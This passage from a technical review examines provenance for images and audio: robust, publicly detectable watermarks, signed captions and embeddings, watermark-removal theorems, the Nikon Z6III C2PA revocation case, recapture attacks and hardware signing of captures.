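Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues had anticipated this problem in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, which asks whether a single image watermark can be unforgeable, survive ordinary processing and be verifiable by anyone using public information.

Without the requirement to survive processing, the answer is a simple yes. Their lowest-bit scheme signs every color value $x_i$ halved and rounded down, and hides the signature's bits $\sigma_i$ in the part that rounding discarded:

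$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}\big(sk, \lfloor x/2 \rfloor\big), \qquad x'_i = 2\lfloor x_i/2 \rfloor + \sigma_i.$$

A forger must either break the signature scheme or find a different picture with the same halved values. Two such pictures can differ by at most one brightness step at any pixel, so they look identical. This prevents a forger from copying the signature onto another picture or meaningfully editing the signed one.

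For the robust version, they replace the halved values with an embedding $e$, a list of numbers in which a trained network summarizes the picture. Pictures that look alike should have similar embeddings. The signer computes

$$e = \mathrm{Embed}(x), \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, e), \qquad x' = \mathrm{Encode}(x, \sigma \,\|\, e),$$

where Encode is a robust watermark. The verifier reads $\sigma$ and $e$ from the picture, checks the signature, computes a fresh embedding and accepts the picture if the two embeddings are similar enough.

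The team proves that the combined scheme survives any processing that both the watermark and the embedding survive, if the watermark has room for the signature and the embedding together and adding it leaves the embedding nearly unchanged. The combined scheme's error rate is at most the sum of the watermark's and the embedding's error rates, plus a negligible amount for the signature scheme.

This approach still lacks an embedding that attackers can't manipulate. Fairoze and colleagues tested networks that recognize altered copies of pictures. They measured how often each network rated a true copy as more similar to the original than an unrelated picture. Without an attacker, the two best networks, DINOv2 and SSCD, were right about 99% of the time. The team then changed each pixel by up to four brightness steps out of 256 to make the networks rate copies as less similar and unrelated pictures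 as more similar. SSCD's score fell to 5.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

That figure combines two attacks. Making copies of a picture stop matching only causes a genuine signature to fail, whereas making unrelated pictures match allows forgery. The second attack works too, as the forged fingerprint matches in the October 2026 registry benchmark show. Fairoze and colleagues also point to NeuralHash, a picture-matching network that Apple put on users' devices in 2021. Researchers soon found ways to make unrelated pictures match.

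DINOv2 resisted the attack noticeably better than the other networks. Better networks were generally harder to fool, though the correlation was weak, and the team hopes that future networks that see images more as humans do will be even harder to fool. The test used a basic attack with only 20 steps, so an attack designed for one network would probably do more damage.

Fairoze and colleagues were less concerned about capacity, which they thought unlikely to prevent deployment, although the TrustMark watermark they considered could carry no more than about 200 bits. They suggested either compressing the embedding or storing it with the signature in a database and putting only a reference in the picture. The second option is the pointer design with a signed description of the picture added to the record, much like the fingerprint check that Collomosse and Parsons proposed.

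Later work largely supports them on capacity. A secure sketch needs far less room than a full embedding, and Yang fitted a signature, a message, a helper and error correction into 1,024 bits. *README* also addresses capacity. Neither advance makes the description of the content harder to manipulate. Yang's feature doesn't come from a trained network, yet attackers could still manipulate it in every attempt, so replacing neural networks with fixed formulas doesn't solve the problem.

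### Captions and learned descriptions

Compression rarely changes what a picture shows, so MetaSeal's signed caption should be more stable than a description based on pixels. But the signature check uses only the caption and signature from the QR code, so it succeeds even if the caption describes a different picture. Zhou and colleagues treat comparing the caption with the picture as a supplementary check, and a verifier who skips it has not tied the signature to the picture's content.

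The MetaSeal paper predicts that replay attacks will fail because attackers lack the private key. Without the key, an attacker can't sign a new caption but can still copy an old caption along with its signature. MetaSeal's protection against this copying comes from keeping its network private.

Zhou and colleagues tested that protection on pictures with similar content. In one attack, they blended the extracted QR code faintly into the new picture. In the other, they trained a substitute network on the full training data and used it to embed the code. The genuine extractor recovered no readable code in either case. The paper shows example pictures but gives no success rates. The substitute failed because separately trained networks hide information in different ways, so the test doesn't apply to an attacker who obtains the genuine network.

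MetaSeal can also reveal edits. Painting over part of a marked picture damages the corresponding part of the extracted QR code, which shows roughly where the change was. Edits to more than about 10% of the pixels often made the code unreadable. With smaller edits, the QR code's error correction may repair the damage, so the signature still verifies and somebody has to look at the extracted code to notice the edit. Zhou and colleagues suggest training a classifier to do this instead.

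DeepSignature's numerical description can record details that a caption leaves out. According to PulseAugur, a site that summarizes new papers, checking the source requires only the signer's public key, and a separate comparison of numerical descriptions can detect tampering. DeepSignature's perfect verification rate on edited pictures is encouraging for the source check, but it doesn't show how many edits the comparison caught or whether an attacker with the network could make an altered picture match. Such an attack will matter more once the team publishes its trained networks.

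*PP-Mark* argues that attackers can optimize a fake against any public detector, so it ties the mark to the circumstances in which a model generated the picture. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the secrets in it. A forger then has to produce a consistent proof as well as fool the detector. If this works as intended, it answers the objection about manipulated detectors for AI-generated pictures. It doesn't help a news agency sign photographs, because they have no generation process to prove.

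### Small edits that change the meaning

All these descriptions have to ignore compression but notice changes in meaning. If $T$ is the number of feature bits that may change, a designer needs

$$d_{\text{processing}} \le T < d_{\text{edit}},$$

where $d_{\text{processing}}$ is the largest change that harmless processing causes and $d_{\text{edit}}$ is the smallest change that a meaningful edit causes. If some edits change the feature less than compression does, no value of $T$ works.

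Yang and colleagues had trouble distinguishing harmless processing from even a completely different recording. Before testing, they required $T$ to be at least three times the largest change from harmless processing, and any two different recordings to be more than $2T$ apart. None of their three candidate features met these requirements. The best one changed by up to 61 bits under harmless processing, so $T$ would have had to be at least 183 and $2T$ at least 366, but unrelated recordings typically differed by only about 252. They then adopted a less strict rule and set $T$ to 12 bits, which still accepted 99.7% of the harmlessly processed copies in that screening.

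A small edit is much harder to catch than a different recording. Removing the word "not" from a ten-second statement might affect only one or two of the 32 stretches of time. The feature also ignores everything above 1,270 Hz, where consonants such as "s" have most of their energy. An attacker could read the payload, edit the words and embed the payload again. Yang and colleagues didn't test this, so nobody knows how often the edited recording would stay within the 12-bit tolerance.

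Yang's image feature holds about as much detail as a 16-by-16-pixel thumbnail. In a picture 1,024 pixels wide, each of those pixels would cover an area 64 pixels across. Changing the station's name on a distant sign in the railway picture would probably flip few of the 255 bits, if any. The stronger binding also failed to separate 20 of 34 pairs of photographs of the same scene. Two such photographs can differ in meaning, for instance if a person is holding a knife in only one of them.

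A more detailed description helps with these edits but makes the signature more fragile. In MetaSeal, a caption that names only the main object would fit many other pictures, while a detailed one needs a denser, less robust QR code. Adelsbach and colleagues gave a related warning in 2003 that signing only the perceptually significant parts of a work leaves room for attack.

The definitions in these papers take as given which edits are acceptable, and deciding that is the hardest part. Fairoze and colleagues define a good embedding relative to a list of acceptable transformations, and Zhou and colleagues ask for a description that stays the same under harmless changes and differs after malicious ones. Cropping could be harmless or malicious, since it can remove an app's buttons from a screenshot or the second half of a confrontation.

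Later systems have mostly avoided this objection. MetaSeal relies on a private network and on people inspecting the extracted code, and Yang claims only that an accepted picture has a feature close to a signed one. That is enough for labelling synthetic media, but not for a court or newsroom that wants to know whether a photograph is unaltered.

One alternative to accepting anything that looks similar is to approve particular operations. Help Net Security's *New image signature can survive cropping, stop deepfakes from hijacking trust* reports on a University of Pisa method that keeps a signature valid after cropping. In principle, a signer can do this by hashing a picture in blocks and signing the list of hashes, so that the remaining blocks still verify after a crop. An edited sign in the picture would then fail the check, however small the sign. Ordinary JPEG compression would also fail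 unless the scheme made an exception for it.

A registry can hold more detail. *Dual-Guard* (2026), a watermark for diffusion models, stores about 64 kilobytes of reference data for each picture, thousands of times as much as Yang's 76-bit helper. It compares a suspicious picture with this reference block by block and marks the areas that appear to have changed. A version without the reference data takes less storage but locates edits less precisely. The design assumes that the attacker doesn't know the keys in the record, so it suits checks by the picture's owner better than public checks.

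A signed record could also include a small copy of the original picture. In the railway example, the third person could compare the screenshot side by side with the operator's signed copy. This comparison needs no threshold, but a person has to check every picture, and the copy has to be large enough for the sign to be legible.

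## Failures that remain in every combination

All three designs fail if someone has removed the marks, if the picture never had any, or if the signer made a false statement. Tying a signature to a picture's content makes the signature harder to reuse on another picture, but it doesn't solve these problems.

### Erasure

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, proved that resynthesis can remove a broad class of watermarks. Their theorem assumes that the watermark's total change to the picture, measured as the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes, stays below a limit $\Delta$. Resynthesis adds randomness of size $\sigma$ to each number in a model's internal description of the picture. If a detector wrongly flags a share $\epsilon_1$ of unmarked pictures, the share $\epsilon_2$ of marked pictures that it misses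 is at least

$$\epsilon_2 \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\epsilon_1) - \frac{L\Delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $L$ measures how much of the watermark's change reaches the internal description. If $L\Delta/\sigma$ is 1, a detector that flags 1% of unmarked pictures misses at least 91% of marked ones. If the ratio is 4, the minimum is only 5%, so a good detector could still work.

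This limit applies to every possible detector, including one with a secret key, so better extractors and error-correcting codes can't overcome it. It also applies to signatures hidden in the pixels. If an operator embeds two unrelated marks of equal strength, their combined change is about 1.4 times as large as one mark's, which lowers the minimum miss rate in the first example only from 91% to 82%.

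The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because $\Delta$ is a total over the whole picture while $\sigma$ applies to each number separately. In a color picture of 256 by 256 pixels, a watermark with a PSNR of 47 decibels typically changes each color value by about one brightness step, but $\Delta$ is about 505 steps. If the noise were added directly to the pixels, where $L$ is 1, a ratio of 1 would require about 505 steps of noise per value. That would leave nothing of the picture, since brightness has only 256 steps. Provable removal at good quality therefore depends on an internal description that already discards most of the watermark. Zhao and colleagues also prove that the output will look good if the model can restore the unmarked picture from the same amount of noise, but not every model can.

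Real detectors did worse than the theoretical limit. In tests on 500 photographs and 500 generated images, resynthesis defeated the detectors for three of four watermarks more than 99% of the time. The fourth, StegaStamp, was harder to defeat, but it also changes pictures much more, with a PSNR of about 28.5 decibels. All four are older methods. Nemecek and colleagues cite more recent evidence from a 2024 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The winning system also used resynthesis, and it removed a variety of watermarks while keeping visual quality high.

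Zhao and colleagues suggest semantic watermarks as an alternative. These fall outside the theorem because they can change the picture substantially, as long as it still looks natural and shows similar content. Tree-Ring, one such watermark, resisted the team's attack, but it can't mark an existing photograph. Semantic watermarks may not keep their advantage, because Cao and colleagues describe a later regeneration attack that starts from noise containing no watermark information.

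Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, reached a more general result. They call a watermark *strong* if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without significantly reducing quality, and *weak* if it resists only a specified set of changes. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

- The attacker can judge whether a changed output is still as good a response to the original prompt.
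- The attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality and that, if repeated, soon lead to an essentially random choice among all the good responses.

The attacker doesn't need the watermark's key or even to know which watermark was used. But the theorem guarantees only another output of equal quality, which may not show the same thing. That would be enough for someone who wants any convincing picture of a flooded station, but it's less useful to someone who wants to remove the watermark from a particular picture already circulating.

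Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested both assumptions on watermarked text and found them weak. Even after up to 1,000 small edits, language models correctly identified which of two starting texts an edited text came from in all 4,555 tests. The best automatic judge of quality scored only 77% against human judgments. Attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time on average, but the rate fell to about 10% when counting only texts that people judged still good.

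These results suggest that watermark removal is far less inevitable for text, but they don't carry over to images, where resynthesis works differently. Text watermarks also remain partly vulnerable, because an attacker needs only a good response that the detector misses, not a random good response, and a text can lose its watermark while still resembling the original. If the attacker can also query a public detector, a 10% success rate per attempt is less reassuring, because at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 65% of the time.

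Less evidence exists on erasing embedded signatures. Yang and colleagues tested an early version of APC on 30 clips with an attacker who knew where the payload was. Their simple attack had to lower the PESQ quality score by 1.28 points, a large loss, to erase the signature, but a more skilled attacker would probably do less damage. The researchers have since fixed a flaw in that version that let an attacker erase the signature with almost no change in quality. They warn that attacks tailored to APC's public layout can still make verification fail with small changes in measured quality.

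A watermark can still be useful without stopping every attacker. Zhang and colleagues accept that weak watermarks can make misinformation more expensive or inconvenient to produce. Most people who repost the railway picture have no reason to attack its watermark.

### Whether the layers fail together

A second mark helps most when it survives the processing that destroys the first. Suppose a learned watermark survives in 95% of copies and an embedded signature in 80%. The table compares two extremes. Under full dependence, any copy that loses the watermark also loses the signature.

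| | Independent failures | Full dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Both marks survive | 76% | 80% |
| At least one survives | 99% | 95% |
| Neither survives | 1% | 5% |

If the watermark and signature fail independently, adding the signature reduces the share of copies without any mark from 5% to 1%. The share stays at 5% if every copy that loses its watermark also loses its signature, though the signature still adds proof to the copies that retain it.

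Resynthesis pushes the marks towards full dependence because it replaces the signal that carries both of them. As a hypothetical example, suppose 90% of copies go through ordinary compression and 10% through resynthesis. Within each group, the two marks fail independently:

| | Learned watermark survives | Signature survives | At least one survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary compression | 99% | 90% | 99.9% |
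| Resynthesis | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| All copies | 89.6% | 81% | 90.4% |

In total, 90.4% of copies keep at least one mark, less than one percentage point more than with the watermark alone. If the marks failed independently, their overall survival rates would predict 98%. A test that applies only ordinary compression would show none of this shortfall.

Speech enhancement, which removes noise from recordings, is a milder, everyday form of neural processing. How many of APC's signatures survive it depends on the software and its setting, as Yang and colleagues found on 300 signed clips of clean speech:

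| Processing | Signatures verified | PESQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 3.81 |
| DNS64 | 82.7% | 3.65 |
| DNS64, with half of the input mixed back in | 97.3% | 3.88 |
| DeepFilterNet3 | 62.0% | 3.19 |
| DeepFilterNet3, limited to 12 dB of noise reduction | 83.0% | 3.48 |
| DeepFilterNet3, limited to 6 dB of noise reduction | 87.0% | 3.48 |

The default setting of DeepFilterNet3 destroyed more than a third of the signatures, even though nobody was trying to attack them. The clips had no added noise, so the results may differ for the noisy recordings that people actually clean up.

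Yang and colleagues tested only the signature in this experiment, so their results don't show whether a learned watermark would survive in the clips that lost their signatures. Suppose AudioSeal survived DeepFilterNet3 in 90% of clips. At least one mark would then remain in 90% to 100% of them, depending on how much the failures overlapped. Only a test of both marks on the same clips could narrow that range.

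A learned audio watermark may help, since AudioSeal survived one neural codec well in its developers' tests. Yang and colleagues also point to newer marks that generators place in the compressed codes from which they build a sound. Unlike APC's signature, these marks are designed for resynthesis. A second mark with a different weakness would help an operator more than another mark of the same kind.

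In the pointer design, if a file has lost its own manifest, the verifier needs both a readable watermark and a working registry to recover it. With a 95% chance of reading the watermark and a 98% chance that the registry responds, recovery succeeds 93% of the time. The verifier can also use a fingerprint to find the manifest, but watermarks and fingerprints often fail on the same copies.

### What a missing mark means

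*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) states that missing credentials leave a picture's origin unresolved. Bayes' rule shows how much, or how little, a missing mark should change a viewer's mind. Let $p$ be the probability that a picture is AI-generated before the check, and $r$ the share of comparable AI-generated pictures that have a readable mark. If the detector never flags an authentic picture, then

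$$P(\text{AI} \mid \text{no mark}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)}.$$

Suppose the third person in the railway example initially thinks the picture is equally likely to be real or AI-generated. The following shares are hypothetical:

| Situation | Share of AI pictures with a readable mark | Chance that an unmarked picture is AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Generators mark 60% of pictures, and 90% of marks survive | 54% | 32% |
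| Generators mark 95% of pictures, and 95% of marks survive | 90% | 9% |
| The maker deliberately avoids marks | 5% | 49% |

In the first row, the missing mark is weak evidence that the picture is real. Nearly universal marking makes the evidence much stronger, but only for pictures from people who don't care whether their pictures are marked. The last row shows that the check is almost worthless for pictures from people who want to deceive. The average marking rate is therefore the wrong number to use for a picture that someone had a reason to disguise.

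A missing camera signature is just as easy to misread. If 2% of authentic photographs had a readable signature and no fakes did, finding no signature would raise the probability that the railway picture is AI-generated from 50% to only 50.5%. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) worry that people will still discredit authentic media that lack provenance. They suggest that public tools show only high-confidence results and leave weaker signals to forensic investigators.

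Showing a result only when a tool finds a watermark or signature would prevent some mistakes, but viewers would still have to interpret the lack of a result for most pictures. A label such as "origin unknown" would be more accurate than "no AI detected".

### Valid signatures on false statements

A valid manifest can contain false statements, so trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer, as Young and colleagues write. Even true statements can mislead, as when a photographer stages a flood and signs an accurate record of when the camera took the picture. Content binding wouldn't detect the staging, because the picture is the one the photographer signed.

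A learned AI watermark can reveal the use of AI even when the manifest hides it, but it can't expose a staged scene, a false caption or fakery made without AI.

Viewers can also mistake an unsigned detail for a signed one. C2PA lets signers exclude parts of a file from the hash, partly for privacy, since a photographer may want to delete a picture's location later. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) changed the unsigned GPS location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a validator displayed the false location without reporting a problem. The signature worked as specified, but a viewer would reasonably assume that it covered the location.

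They found a similar weakness in timestamps. A timestamp covers the manifest's signature, but nothing in the signed data refers back to the timestamp, so someone can remove it and attach another. An honest timestamp authority certifies only the current time, so the new timestamp should make a picture look newer than it is, not older. That can still cast doubt on a genuine photograph by suggesting it was signed long after the event.

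Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures, although they consider its underlying cryptography sound. Their examples concern how the specification uses the cryptography and how validators present the results. Developers can fix these problems, but no revision could ensure that signers are honest. The researchers report that version 2.3 of the specification and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, while version 2.4, from April 2026, didn't address any of their remaining concerns.

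### Compromised signers and the Nikon case

A valid signature can also be untrustworthy. An attacker may have stolen the private key, a certificate authority may have issued a certificate to an impostor, or a genuine device may have signed something it shouldn't have. The usual remedy is revocation, in which the authority declares a certificate no longer valid.

Nikon's Z6III camera shows how this can go wrong without any theft. On August 27, 2025, Nikon released a firmware update that let the camera sign its photographs in the C2PA format, which it said would enable "users to prove that a photo was taken with a Nikon camera" (Nikon, 2025). Eight days later, Nikon confirmed a fault in the feature and then suspended the service.

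Adam Horshack, a photographer, discovered that the Nikon Z6 III's multiple-exposure mode could make the camera sign images it hadn't taken. He later got his own camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airplane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) quotes an email in which Nikon told users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. The email said that the credentials on pictures they had already taken "cannot be used as proof of provenance."

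Revoking the certificates didn't fully solve the problem. PetaPixel reports that suspending the service did not stop cameras with existing certificates from signing new pictures, as long as their owners kept them disconnected from Nikon's online service. Nikon's manual page *New Setup Menu Item* confirms that a camera still displays its certificate as valid if it hasn't reconnected since a revocation.

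Validators were a bigger problem, because by default the available tools didn't check for revocation. When Horshack turned the check on, his pictures correctly failed. In 2026, Golaszewski and colleagues found that Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature on an AI image from a Z6III as valid. Another validator marked it invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

C2PA makes revocation checks optional because of privacy concerns. The only method it permits has the verifier ask about an individual certificate, which can reveal whose pictures the verifier is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that downloadable lists of revoked certificates, which C2PA forbids, would protect privacy better. A verifier could check the list locally, so the authority wouldn't learn which certificate it was checking.

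Revocation also harms honest users. Every photographer who had used the Nikon feature lost the proof attached to their pictures. The fault had existed since the launch, so nobody could use dates to separate their signatures from improper ones. If an attacker had instead stolen a previously secure key on a known day, trusted timestamps could have preserved the signatures made before the theft.

Signatures hidden in the media are the hardest to revoke. A system like APC checks them offline with a stored public key, so it keeps accepting signatures made with a stolen key until someone updates the verifier's list. Removing the key also makes all of the signer's earlier recordings unverifiable. A date inside the signed message doesn't help, because anyone with the stolen key can backdate it. An operator could limit the damage by changing keys often, for instance monthly, but verifiers would then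 need a longer list of keys.

### Recapture

Someone can display the generated railway picture on a good screen and photograph it with a signing camera. The camera's statement that it took the picture is true, its signature is valid, and content binding succeeds because the signature covers exactly what the sensor recorded. A viewer would still be wrong to take the signature as proof that the flood happened.

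Sound has the same problem. Yang and colleagues exclude re-recorded sound from APC's guarantee because a recording of a loudspeaker is a new recording. If a cloned voice were played through a loudspeaker, a recorder that signs its files would add its own valid signature to the result.

A learned watermark offers a partial defense. If it survives the rephotography, the picture will have both a camera's manifest and an AI watermark, a contradiction that a joint check could catch. The defense fails if the watermark is lost or the picture came from a generator that doesn't add one.

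*On-Device Watermarking* (Kherraz, 2025) suggests recording depth as well. Phones and cameras that measure distance could include the measurements in the signed record, so a verifier could notice that a supposedly real scene is as flat as a screen. This should work better for a nearby face than for a distant landscape, which can look almost flat to a depth sensor, and it has no obvious equivalent for sound. The paper also suggests training a model to recognize the traces that screens, prints and loudspeakers leave. That is a narrower task than recognizing all AI-generated media, but it would still become a contest between detectors and forgers. The paper doesn't test either idea.

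### The case for signing captures in hardware

Kherraz proposes to stop relying on watermarks for AI-generated pictures and sound and focus on signing authentic ones, but he raises recapture as a weakness of this approach. A chip beside the image sensor or microphone would sign the data at the moment of capture. Each chip would have its own key or set of keys, and the record would use the C2PA format.

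His most persuasive argument is that an attacker gains much less from removing a mark that certifies real media than from removing an AI watermark. Without the watermark, a fake can pass as real, whereas removing a camera's signature only leaves an authentic photograph without proof.

He also considers camera makers easier to regulate than AI developers, because there are fewer of them and anyone can run an open model without a watermark. He cites Blu-ray as a precedent, whose licensing body gives each player its own keys and can revoke those of hacked players. Signed captures would also help against fakes that don't involve AI, such as an old war photograph presented as a new one.

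The Blu-ray comparison is weaker than it looks because a film studio can refuse to let an unlicensed player read its discs, but a social network can't reasonably refuse every photograph from a camera that doesn't sign its images. Nikon's experience shows that hardware makers can get signing wrong within days of launch. Young and colleagues conclude that conventional cameras that work offline can't provide high-confidence provenance, and that devices need secure enclaves, which are protected areas of hardware that isolate keys and signing from other software. Version 2.3 of C2PA lets certificates record how secure the signing device is, so validators can treat weakly protected cameras with more caution.

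Kherraz acknowledges two further difficulties. Nearly every published picture has been edited, if only by the phone's own software, and any edit breaks the original signature, so viewers would need the original and an easy way to compare it with the published version. A unique key could identify a photographer from other pictures taken with the same camera, which might endanger journalists. Giving each chip a set of keys to choose from at random would make this tracing harder, but not impossible.

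Signing photos and videos in the camera doesn't remove the need for a watermark, because social networks strip a camera's manifest as easily as a generator's. Young and colleagues recommend pairing a secure manifest with a watermark that can be used to recover it. The recommendation comes from Microsoft, which helped found C2PA and has an interest in its success, but it fits the evidence on lost metadata.

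Newsrooms are the most promising place for Kherraz's approach because they know their photographers and control much of the editing. Canon (2026) has introduced a C2PA system for news organizations that applies trusted timestamps and lets staff verify a picture's history, including edits, before publication. Reuters worked with Canon on it before the launch. Most existing consumer devices don't sign anything, so a missing signature will mean little to the general public for years. The European marking rules also require generated pictures to be labeled as synthetic, which a camera signature doesn't do. Signing captures therefore deserves more effort as a supplement to marking AI output.

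### Remaining failures by design

The table shows how each failure affects the three designs and where a design offers some protection.

| Failure | Side by side | Watermark as pointer | Signature inside the media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate erasure | Deleting the manifest is easy; removing the watermark takes more work | Erasing the watermark cuts off the record, unless a fingerprint finds it | Resynthesis can remove the signature and a learned watermark together |
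| No mark found | Origin unknown | Origin unknown; the registry may also be unavailable | Origin unknown |
| False statement | Signature verifies; an AI watermark may contradict it | Signature verifies; an earlier record may contradict it | Signature verifies; a separate AI watermark may contradict it |
| Stolen or misused key | Verifiers can check revocation, but many tools don't | Verifiers can check revocation, and the registry can withdraw records | Offline verifiers accept the key until someone updates their list |
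| Recapture by a signing device | New manifest is valid; a surviving AI watermark would conflict with it | A surviving watermark leads to the generator's record | Old signature is probably lost; the device may add a new, valid one |
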